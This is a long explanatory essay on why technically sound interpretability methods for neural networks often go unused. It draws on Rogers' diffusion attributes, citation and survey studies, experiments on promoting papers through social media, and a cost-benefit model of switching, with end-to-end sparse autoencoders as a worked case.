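# Why sound interpretability methods go unused, and what makes researchers take up a new one

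## What interpretability methods are, and what it means to adopt one

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules by which it turns an input into an answer. Those rules emerge in training, as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers hope to do once they can read these rules: watch a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour by editing its internals, predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and extract knowledge that the network has and people lack.

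An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out such things, usually by examining or changing a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Many papers propose new ones. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method. This share is approximate, because the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. It is much harder to establish how many of those methods were ever used by anyone other than their creators.

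### Four methods

Activation patching tests whether one piece of a network matters for one behaviour by replacing its activation with the value it had on a different input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

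A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the input is in Italian. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes find correlations, so a probe may detect information that the network never uses.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the original network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will match one recognisable concept.

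Like an SAE, a transcoder uses only a few dictionary items at a time, but it learns to predict a network component's output from that component's input. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, while an SAE describes the network's state at one point.

### Correct, useful, cited, used

A method is technically sound if it does what its authors claim under the conditions they tested. Activation patching shows how narrow this property is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that responds only when both A and B do. Suppose a researcher pastes activations from a working run into a run where the behaviour is broken. Restoring A or B alone does nothing, so the experiment finds only C. Pasting broken activations into a working run instead reveals all three components. If C needs only one of A and B, the first experiment finds all three and the second misses A and B. Both experiments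 are sound, but a paper that used just one of them to claim it had found the complete mechanism could still be wrong.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that smaller choices, namely the metric and how the input is corrupted, could also lead to different results on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a ten-step sample checklist for auditing a patching study. So nobody can say whether activation patching is correct until someone specifies the settings and the claim.

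Usefulness depends on what somebody wants to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets the demanding standard that findings about a model should lead to decisions people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. A scientist who wants to know how a network does arithmetic can find a method useful even if it doesn't meet that standard. In either case, a sound method may be useless because it answers a question nobody has or takes more effort or resources than the answer is worth.

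Adoption, or uptake, of a method means that researchers who did not create it use it repeatedly. A citation means only that a later paper mentions the work. Adoption does not guarantee that a method is useful. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts, all of whom had used methods that involve altering a model's input and observing how the output changes. Only 4 of the 15 thought the explanation methods they used satisfied their goals.

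### From publication to routine use

A researcher who did not invent a method has to hear of it, judge it worth the trouble, try it, and use it again on a later project before it becomes routine.

Researchers can easily miss a method when it is competing with several hundred papers. Even those who know the literature have many methods to choose from. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for interpretability research that has a library of 32 basic methods in eleven families. The paper treats choosing among them as a problem in itself.

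To judge a method, a researcher has to compare it with what they do now. Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives, so readers have to guess how much better the new method is. Readers may also judge a method by something other than its merit. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, practitioners cited ease of implementation more often than rigorous research backing.

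At the trial stage, the obstacles are practical. According to Orgad and colleagues, a user must understand model internals well and know specialised software libraries, and people outside the field rarely learn these things when a simpler option is available. Most methods also need direct access to a model's weights and activations, so outside researchers cannot try them on proprietary models.

Using a method again for a second project is the easiest step to overlook, because a single trial and the start of regular use look the same in a published paper. Researchers may not return to a method if the trial gave an ambiguous result or a newer version has appeared since. This stage can be slow. In a classic study from diffusion research, the branch of social science that studies how new practices spread, Ryan and Gross (1943) found that hybrid corn took more than ten years to spread in Iowa,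 and that most farmers planted it in only a fraction of their fields in the first years.

Adoption doesn't always follow the four steps in order. *Nursing innovation*, summarising a 2004 review of research on health services by Greenhalgh and colleagues, describes it as iterative and often not sequential. For example, a doctoral student who inherits a colleague's code may run a method for months before judging it.

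The standard account of what people consider when they judge an innovation comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), he drew together more than 500 studies from farming, medicine, education and other fields. He named five attributes of an innovation that affect its uptake.

| Attribute | What the potential adopter asks | An interpretability example |
|---|---|---|
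| Relative advantage | Is it better than what I have? | An SAE that spots harmful requests no better than a probe gives a probe user no reason to switch. |
| Compatibility | Does it fit my habits, needs and tools? | A researcher who already patches neurons can patch SAE dictionary items in the same kind of experiment. |
| Complexity | How hard is it to understand and use? | Path patching, which tests one connection between two components, demands more decisions than patching a single component. |
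| Trialability | Can I experiment before I commit? | A downloadable, pre-trained SAE spares a newcomer the work of training one. |
| Observability | Can I see what it does for others? | A patched answer that moves from "Rome" to "Paris" makes a plot that any reader can follow. |

These attributes are perceptions. *Integrating Models of Diffusion and Behavior to Predict Innovation Adoption* defines relative advantage as the adopter's belief that the innovation is better than what exists, so a method's real advantage doesn't count if nobody has noticed it. The attributes are also unweighted. *The views of health guideline developers on the use of automation*, which applies Rogers' scheme to software for reviewing medical evidence, notes that some attributes may matter more in one setting or population than in another. The scheme is therefore a good checklist but predicts adoption poorly, because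 some attribute will nearly always fit the outcome after the fact.

### Counting users

Nobody keeps a register of who uses which method, so anyone who wants to measure adoption has to work from traces.

Citations are the easiest evidence of adoption to collect. A raw count includes papers that criticize a method or only mention it in their introduction, along with those that use it, so the better studies sort citations by purpose. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, automatically labels citations as giving background, using a method or comparing results. The "method" label is the relevant one, though it can also mean that the later paper borrowed a dataset. Sorting also can't correct for missing citations, since authors who run a method through a software library may credit only the library.

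Software downloads are an imperfect measure of use, although they seem to reflect what researchers do more directly than some other measures. Automated testing systems can download a package every time they run, while a laboratory that depends on it may install it once and keep it for a year. If a library bundles many methods, its download count also does not show which ones people ran.

The best evidence of adoption is probably use in later papers by other people, found by reading their methods sections. This is slow, but keyword searches are a poor substitute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes searching for papers on "mechanistic interpretability", the branch of the field that studies the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. The phrase alone also returned work unrelated to neural networks, adding "neural networks" excluded relevant papers, and the Web of Science database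 returned just 24 results. Searches for individual methods are also unreliable, because one method can have several names. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, so a search for "activation patching" would miss users who learned the technique under another name. They advise against the term "causal tracing" because people use it both for one variant and for a broader class. Even reading the papers won't identify researchers who tried a method, got nothing from it and published nothing.

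### What citations and a survey show about influence

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) combined several of these approaches to measure how interpretability has influenced natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling human language. They began with the 9,248 papers published at two leading NLP conferences from 2018 to 2023, 477 of which were on interpretability and analysis. They added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, which gave a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. They used a classifier to predict the subject of papers from outside the two conferences. When they checked it against 556 papers annotated by hand, it had found only 42% of the interpretability papers but had never applied the label wrongly, so the counts that rely on it are probably too low.

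Interpretability research is well cited. Among the conference papers, whose subjects were known rather than inferred, interpretability work received 2,283 citations, and only 846 of them (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability work made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models but only 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

The citations look less impressive when sorted by purpose. Researchers cited the influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other subjects drew mostly method citations, which is unsurprising because many of them introduced popular models and datasets. According to Semantic Scholar's labels, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper, and Mosbach and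 colleagues concluded that interpretability findings probably do not drive the most influential work. However, they also examined 456 papers from outside the field that were labeled as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over 33% of these proposed new methods.

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Of these outsiders, 60% said that interpretability research gave them research ideas, and 65% said that it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only 9 of the 138 respondents said that it had no effect on their work. 72% of respondents called it very important for work on bias, while 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models. Most thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but few thought progress would have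 been impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than the outsiders did.

Orgad and colleagues cite this study as showing that the field's impact is mainly conceptual. That is a fair reading of the citation purposes, but it is blunter than anything Mosbach and colleagues wrote, since they offered the new-method papers as counterexamples to the criticism that interpretability never improves models.

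A larger caveat for the question of adoption is that the study mostly measured the reach of findings and ideas. The survey asked how often people use *concepts* from interpretability, with examples including probing and the "residual stream" (the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer). A researcher can think in terms of the residual stream every day without ever running a patching experiment. The citation graph started from two NLP conferences, so it leaves out many papers from general machine-learning conferences and much of the mechanistic work that appears on forums and company blogs. PhD students made up 41% of the survey's respondents. Mosbach and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot that cannot show the impact of the work then appearing, so they can't show the impact of work from 2025 and 2026 either.

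### Failure or verdict

Even if we could count a method's users perfectly and found none beyond its authors, we would not know whether anything had gone wrong. Other researchers may have overlooked a good tool, or they may have looked at it and correctly decided that it was not worth having.

Rogers warned that researchers who study how innovations spread tend to assume that an innovation is good and that everyone ought to adopt it, a habit known as pro-innovation bias. The assumption was safe in his best-known case of failure, a two-year health campaign to persuade residents of the Peruvian village of Los Molinos to boil their drinking water. The campaign largely failed, in part because villagers associated boiled water with being ill. Rogers could treat their refusal as a failure of communication because medicine had long since established the value of boiling water. Interpretability methods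 seldom have such independent confirmation of their value.

At least one interpretability method seems to have fallen out of use for good reason. An early form of activation patching corrupted the input by adding random noise to it. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have not used this variant much recently, especially because the corruption sometimes fails. With slightly less noise than was originally used, the model can still recover the right answer. Their report on usage draws on their experience as practitioners, not a count, but the technical problem they describe is a reason to avoid the variant however many people still use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer a broader objection, that many existing explanation methods are broken or misleading and the field would do best to discard them. If that is true, low uptake of those methods is good for the field.

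Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence beyond usage figures. Some of this evidence is about how the method performs against simpler alternatives on a task that somebody cares about. The rest is about why people don't use it, since a researcher who tried it twice and gave up has judged the method in a way that someone who never heard of it has not. Evidence about non-users is scarce even in health care, where adoption has been studied for much longer. *Beyond Adoption* reports that reviewers in that field found mostly studies of short-term adoption of simple innovations by individuals, and few of people who declined or abandoned an innovation.

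## How researchers come to hear of a method

Whether a researcher hears of a new method depends largely on where its authors announce it, because people who study neural networks do not all read the same things.

### Where methods appear

Researchers who work on language models publish formally at conferences, either general machine-learning ones such as ICML or the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the professional body for NLP. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, first took place in 2018, and the ACL's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Authors often post their papers months before the conference on arXiv, a public server for research that does not require peer review.

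Laboratories also publish on their own sites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released interpretability reports in an online series called the Transformer Circuits thread. These reports can redirect other researchers' work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces a flurry of papers on sparse autoencoders to promising results that Anthropic released in 2023, although NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018.

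Much of the remaining news about methods spreads informally. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are linked discussion sites where people concerned about risks from AI post research and readers comment on it. Discord and Slack host chat groups for interpretability researchers. On X, formerly Twitter, a few accounts with very large followings link to new arXiv papers, usually within days of release.

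Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most work called "mechanistic interpretability" appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Researchers rarely put it on arXiv or sent it to a conference. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing because they thought the findings would help others build dangerous systems. A researcher who followed the field through conference proceedings would have missed most of this work.

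### Two communities

The two audiences formed separately. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of what language networks had learned, and they soon had probes, studies of individual neurons and experiments that altered a network's internals. In 2020, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's attempt to reverse-engineer image classifiers from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The group's approach was new in image research, but when it turned to language models in 2021, others in that field already had similar goals and methods.

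Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrowest technical sense covers only research that identifies causal steps between a network's input and output, while a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural. One covers work by people from the newer community, and the other covers interpretability research of any kind. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' background, so an author who came in through AI safety counts as mechanistic and one with close ties to the ACL does not. This rule makes the division between the groups partly true by definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe are also not neutral observers, since both have earlier papers in the older tradition.

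Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often began their account of the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them had little reason to look for a method from 2018. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that a prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that a mechanistic interpretability community was growing outside the usual venues, and members of that community may have interpreted the researchers' absence from its forums as a lack of interest.

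By 2024 the groups had moved closer, sharing speakers at meetings, and mechanistic researchers were submitting more deliberately to general machine-learning conferences. Neel Nanda, one of the best known of them, conceded on a BlackboxNLP panel that they still tended to avoid the specialised NLP venues. The ACL's former restrictions on preprints had put some of them off.

### One technique under several names

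Researchers can miss earlier work on a method when papers use different names for it, as with activation patching. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues both applied it to neural networks in 2020. Vig's group took its terms from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for working out how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, while Geiger's group used the term "interchange interventions". In 2022, Meng and colleagues called their noise-based version "causal tracing", and Chan and colleagues used the term "resampling ablation". Nanda's guide of the same year credited activation patching to the paper by Meng and colleagues, so a reader who followed that reference would have been led to a 2022 paper rather than the 2020 work.

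These names differ slightly in meaning. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for copying activations from a broken run into a working one, and list "causal tracing" as a name for the reverse. A reader who treats them as interchangeable may expect the wrong evidence from an experiment.

Conversely, one name can cover several techniques. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that some papers use "activation patching" only for swapping in values from another input. Others also use it for ablation, which can mean setting activations to zero or to their average, and at least one includes arbitrary transformations. The paper proposes "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's internal values and "interchange intervention" for the swap. These terms would make papers clearer if everyone adopted them, but for now they are one more convention for readers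 to learn.

Having several names for one method probably hinders adoption by scattering what users have learned about it. Someone who knows the method as causal mediation analysis may never find practical advice published under "activation patching", and may repeat mistakes that other users have already documented.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Methods that partly overlap are harder to sort out than duplicate names. Geiger and his co-authors had been developing causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. To test a proposed algorithm, a researcher makes matching changes inside the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs still agree. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an early use of this analysis in 2020, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from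 another, followed by further theory and applications in 2021 and 2022.

In 2022 Chan and colleagues announced causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum. It tests an explanation by replacing activations with others that the explanation treats as interchangeable and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Their post did not cite Geiger's work at Stanford. One reader commented that the method looked very similar to that work, and another replied that the algorithm was quite different, though it addressed a related problem.

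A researcher who was developing a third approach then listed four differences between the methods. Three were in the kinds of output they allowed, how they scored imperfect explanations, and whether they made changes inside the explanation as well as the network. The fourth was that causal scrubbing made many replacements at once, while the Stanford papers apparently made one at a time. The researcher regarded all four as implementation details of the same basic idea. Another commenter added that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed all but one of the differences. The first researcher later conceded that causal scrubbing could make combinations of replacements that the Stanford method could not, but remained unsure how often this would change the verdict on an explanation.

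*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares both methods with a third and shows that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. For example, an explanation that merely carries the whole input forward and claims that all of it matters will always pass causal scrubbing, because it leaves nothing that the method may replace, but the other methods can reject it. Geiger and colleagues later described causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction, but they too noted a real difference, since causal scrubbing never intervenes on the explanation and uses it only to choose which inputs to swap in.

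Causal scrubbing shares a central idea with the earlier method, but on this evidence it was not simply a reinvention. The two methods can give opposite results, which anyone choosing between them would want to know. The original announcement did not mention this, and no careful comparison appeared until June 2023.

### Casper's charge and the replies

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who had co-written a large survey of interpretability, argued in 2023 that the AI safety community tended to produce such overlaps. He said its interpretability researchers worked in a few places, had close personal ties and shared a forum. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects rather than spend much time reading. Only one of the 21 subsections in his survey was about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, though circuits were arguably the community's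 most popular subject.

Casper's longest example concerned neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The safety community studied these under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Other researchers had studied a closely related problem since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper on word representations had already used "superposition" and "polysemous". Casper thought the safety researchers had known of the entanglement literature but engaged with it too little, though he credited a 2022 paper from the community with a much more thorough discussion. He also argued that one well-publicised method for detecting when a model says false things was a form of probing under a new name, and that the paper introducing it had not engaged with the literature on probes.

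Several readers welcomed the criticism. One saw the same pattern in safety research on learning human values, and another in work on causality. One critic accepted that researchers could pay more attention to neighbouring fields but thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word for the link Casper had drawn. Casper had likened the search for mechanistic explanations to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match a specification, and the critic thought this link was possible but far from obvious. Another reader defended reinvention itself, saying that reframing a known problem has value.

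Causal scrubbing also came up in this discussion. Casper had called it an exciting way to test explanations, but he was less enthusiastic about some work that used it to find explanations by looking for parts of a network that could be scrubbed away. He considered this a form of network compression and perhaps not very new or useful. A reader suggested that causal scrubbing itself might be another rediscovery, this time of Geiger's work. One of the method's authors replied that the team had known that work well, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

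This answer weakens the charge of ignorance, but a missing citation harms readers whatever the authors knew. A citation is one of the few ways someone who reads only forum posts might learn of a method from a conference. Casper's examples show that related work existed and that authors sometimes neglected it, but not how much effort anyone wasted, since an independent version of an idea may be easier to use than the original.

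### Whether publicity helps

If a method is published where its natural audience doesn't read, its authors might hope that a prominent account on X will bring it to that audience. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied two accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share other people's new machine-learning papers. They paired 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki with papers that neither had shared, matching them exactly on year and venue, and closely on topic, number of authors and the authors' citation records.

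Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their controls, and papers shared by Komatsuzaki had a median of 31, against 12. To check whether the accounts had simply picked better papers, the researchers compared peer-review scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference.

They then tried to estimate how much of the gap the sharing itself had caused. Before any correction for unmeasured differences, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. To correct for those differences, they measured how much more likely shared papers were to be highly cited, then subtracted how much more likely they were to be highly rated by reviewers. They reasoned that sharing a paper on X should not change its review scores, so any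 gap in the scores reflects quality that the matching had missed. The corrected estimates were smaller, but all remained above zero.

This correction works only if whatever else made the shared papers citable also raised their review scores to the same extent, which is doubtful. Someone who runs a popular account has good reason to choose papers that many people will want to read and build on, while reviewers grade partly on other things, such as whether the experiments are thorough. Two papers with the same score can therefore differ in appeal before anyone shares either.

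*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem through random assignment. The team was 11 life scientists with an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers at the start, and each took one journal. In each round, a random draw picked five recent articles from each journal, one to tweet about and four to leave alone. In total, the team tweeted about 110 articles and left 440 alone.

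In the five journals with download data, the tweeted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as their controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. After three years, they had about twice as many tweets as the controls. Their citations were 7% higher in one database and 12% higher in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out gains of this size. The team estimated that detecting them would have taken at least 770 tweeted articles for the first database and 330 for the second. The data therefore don't fully support the team's conclusion that attention-seeking on social media has little effect on the scientific literature, though the experiment would probably have detected a doubling of citations.

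Other trials leave it unclear whether promotion raises citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* followed 177 articles, and the journal's official account promoted half of them with a single post each. The promoted articles had no more citations after two years, but they had no more website visits either, so the posts may have reached hardly anyone. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a trial of 162 articles in which promotion raised a measure of online attention but not citations. The median article had only one citation by then, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Branch and colleagues also describe a trial of a much heavier campaign, which included press releases, custom graphics and posts on several platforms. The promoted papers gained 17% and 19% more citations in two databases,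 and a statistically insignificant 11% more in a third.

The results of the matched comparison and the experiments may differ because the matching failed to account for a paper's appeal. But Weissburg and colleagues also estimated the effect on papers that a curator had chosen to share, while the experimenters publicised papers drawn at random. Both results could be right if publicity helps mainly when a paper already has something readers want. The settings also differed. AK and Komatsuzaki shared half of the papers they chose within a day of release, in a field that uses X heavily, while many followers of a popular life scientist are members of the public who will never write a paper and so cannot cite one.

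None of these studies counted how often a method was used. The tweets in Branch's experiment averaged 2,973 views and 18 clicks through to the article, and fewer readers still go on to cite a paper after opening it. Even if the estimates of Weissburg and colleagues are correct, they show only that prominent accounts can make a method better known, not that anyone outside the original team runs it again.

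### Why news may travel further than use

Sociologists make a distinction that helps explain this gap. In a simple contagion, such as the spread of a cold or a piece of news, one contact can be enough. If each contact independently passes it on with probability *p*, a person who has had *k* contacts has caught it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20%, three contacts give about a 49% chance.

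In a complex contagion, people take up a practice only after several others have. In the simplest version, each person has a threshold. Someone with a threshold of three takes up the practice only after three different contacts have, and hearing about it three times from the same colleague does not count. Damon Centola and Michael Macy, who introduced the distinction between simple and complex contagions in 2007, argued that the two need different networks to spread.

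Suppose two research communities share a single member. News of a method can spread from one to the other through that person, since everyone who hears it can repeat it. But if researchers adopt a method only once two of their contacts use it, the shared member may adopt it from contacts in the first community, while nobody in the second then has more than one contact who uses it, so adoption stops there. The method would spread to the second community only if several people in each group had ties to several in the other.

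Researchers can hear of an interpretability method through a single exposure, but they probably take it up only after seeing several trusted colleagues use it. Learning that a method exists takes a minute. Using it takes time away from other work, and the researcher cannot be sure that it will be useful or that reviewers will accept the results. Seeing colleagues use it reduces both worries, and those colleagues can help when the code fails. An account on X can tell a hundred thousand people about a method without giving any of them a colleague who uses it. If this is right, the split between the older and newer communities would slow the use of a method more than the spread of news about it.

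This remains an inference, because the publicity studies did not record how many colleagues a person had seen using a method before taking it up. Finding users clustered in a few groups would not be conclusive, since researchers in the same group also share problems, software and supervisors, any of which could lead them to the same method without one persuading another. The rush to sparse autoencoders after Anthropic's 2023 results is just as ambiguous, since one prestigious source may have been as persuasive as several peers. The threshold probably also varies with the method. Researchers may only need to hear of a technique if they can try it in an afternoon, but they need much better evidence that it will be worthwhile if it demands months of work.

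## The size of the benefit against the cost of switching

Someone who already has a workable method may reasonably turn down a new one even while believing it is better, because changing methods has a cost of its own. An inequality makes this decision explicit. Adopting a new method pays if

*p* × *g* × *n* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the method works on the researcher's own problem, *g* is the gain from each use compared with the current method, *n* is the number of uses, and *C* is the cost of switching. Measuring *g* and *C* in hours of the researcher's time makes the two sides comparable, although some gains, such as a result the current method could not have produced, are hard to convert into hours.

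The gain *g* includes only the adopter's own benefit from the method. If a method makes a paper's conclusions more reliable but reviewers would have accepted the paper anyway, most of the benefit goes to readers, while the author does all the work of switching.

Switching to a new method takes several kinds of work. The researcher has to learn it once, which means reading about it, choosing settings and making beginner's mistakes. Retraining can happen many times, because an SAE or a transcoder fits only the network it was trained on, and usually only one layer of it, so moving to a newer model means training everything again. If earlier results came from the old method, the researcher also has to run both methods on the same network to tell whether a surprising new result reflects the network or the change of method. The researcher then has to justify the choice to readers. Reviewers may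 accept an established method after one sentence, but an unfamiliar one may need a page of justification and extra experiments in each paper until it is well known.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 60% chance of working and would save 2 hours on each of 30 uses if it did. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 × 30 = 36 hours. Learning the method would take 15 hours, training new components 25, and repeating comparisons 10, for a total of 50 hours before any time spent explaining the choice. The researcher therefore doesn't adopt the method, even though it would save 60 hours if it worked.

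Now suppose someone publishes ready-made components, so that obtaining them takes 2 hours instead of 25. The total time needed to switch falls to 27 hours, and the researcher adopts the method even though the method itself hasn't improved.

The table shows how much each quantity would have to change for the benefit to equal the cost, with the others held at their original values.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Break-even value |
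|---|---|---|
| Probability of working (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Gain per use (*g*) | 2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Number of uses (*n*) | 30 | about 42 |
| Learning | 15 hours | 1 hour |
| Training new components | 25 hours | 11 hours |
| Repeating comparisons | 10 hours | none: the total is still 40 hours at zero |

Since *p*, *g* and *n* multiply, raising any one of them by 39% has the same effect. But the probability *p* cannot exceed 1, and the time saved per use, *g*, cannot exceed the time the old method takes. The number of uses, *n*, has no comparable limit and probably varies most between people. A researcher who would use this method 5 times expects to save 6 hours and should decline it even if the components are ready-made, while one who would use it 300 times expects to save 360 hours and should adopt it even if that means training them. Training takes up the largest share of the time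 needed to switch, so shortening it would help most. A better tutorial would change the decision only if it cut the learning time almost to nothing.

Sharing the training can also change the result. If three colleagues in the same position train one set of components between them, they expect a joint benefit of 108 hours. The training takes 25 hours, and learning and comparisons take each person another 25, for a total of 100. Working alone, each would need 50 hours for an expected benefit of 36, and so would be right to decline.

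The inequality applies when the researcher has to spend all 50 hours before finding out whether the method works. Suppose instead that a small test in the first 5 hours shows whether it works. With probability 0.6 it does, and the researcher spends the other 45 hours and saves 60, for a net gain of 15 hours before subtracting the test. Otherwise the researcher stops. The expected gain is 0.6 × 15 − 5 = 4 hours, so the method is now worth trying. This is why trialability, one of Rogers' five attributes, can matter even when adopting the method in full takes just as long.

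### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce a network's activations as closely as it can, whether or not the network makes any use of what the SAE is reproducing. In 2024 Braun, Taylor and colleagues, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed judging the SAE by the network's output instead. During training they put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, let the rest of the network run, and compared its predictions with the ones it would normally make. The two training objectives, each of which the SAE tries to make as small as possible, are:

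- ordinary: ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *φ*‖*c*‖₁
- end-to-end: KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + *φ*‖*c*‖₁

In the ordinary objective, *a* is the activations and *â* is the SAE's reconstruction of them. In the end-to-end objective, *y* and *ŷ* are the network's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the activations, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Both objectives end with the same term, which adds up how strongly the SAE uses its dictionary items, *c*, and discourages it from using many at once.

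They found an example of the waste they hoped to avoid in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They mapped the dictionary items that the two kinds of SAE had learned in a late layer and found a cluster with 593 items from the ordinary SAE and 2 from an end-to-end one. The cluster's items all pointed away from one direction in the activations. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the network's predictions, as long as the first position in the text was left alone. The ordinary SAE had apparently used hundreds of items to describe something that had little effect on those predictions.

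Researchers usually test an SAE by measuring how much worse the network predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstruction. With the same number of dictionary items active per input, end-to-end SAEs worsened predictions less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. In the middle of the network, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active items on average to predict text about as well as an end-to-end SAE did with 28. Doubling the ordinary SAEs' training data or enlarging their dictionaries did not noticeably narrow the gap.

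In the basic version, two training runs from different random starting points learned quite different dictionaries. A second version, which also penalized changes to the activations in later layers, largely fixed this problem and kept most of the gain.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. For the middle layer of GPT-2 small, this meant about 11 hours and 20 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 4 hours and 45 minutes. The extra hours would deter few people, but the added time grows for those who train many SAEs on larger models. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) considers someone training six SAEs on a network's middle layer. With the ordinary objective, that person can stop running the network at the middle layer and use the same saved activations for all six SAEs. End-to-end training requires running the whole network forwards and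 backwards separately for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that this can increase the computation spent running the network by a factor of up to 48.

Karvonen says that this expense limited adoption. He gives no figures on use, and he had reason to see expense as the obstacle because he was proposing a less expensive alternative. But his claim is partly testable because the expense soon fell.

Two papers from early 2025 showed how to get most of the improvement in much less time. One of them, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, describes keeping a trained SAE fixed and adding a small set of weights to the language model to compensate for the SAE's errors. It reports reaching the same loss as end-to-end SAEs 3 to 20 times faster on one of Google's Gemma models and 2 to 10 times faster on one of Meta's Llama models, although the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss on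 Llama. The drawback is that the researcher is then studying an altered model.

Karvonen kept the model fixed, trained SAEs in the ordinary way, and added the end-to-end objective only for the last 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. This closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original network and the network running on the SAE's reconstructions. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the method took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at three of four sparsity settings, but did worse at the sparsest. Braun and colleagues had already suggested starting from ordinary SAEs to save time.

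Other researchers then used end-to-end training, but sparingly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, but the team applied end-to-end fine-tuning to only "a select few" of the SAEs. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses SAEs trained on the KL objective as a baseline for a different method. *ScopeSAE* (2026) includes a short KL fine-tuning run, on about 20 million tokens, as a side experiment. End-to-end training isn't the main tool in any of these papers. Google's team had the software, the computing power and a recipe that adds a few percent to a training run. Even a few percent adds up over hundreds of SAEs, but the extra computation alone seems unlikely to explain why the team didn't apply it more widely.

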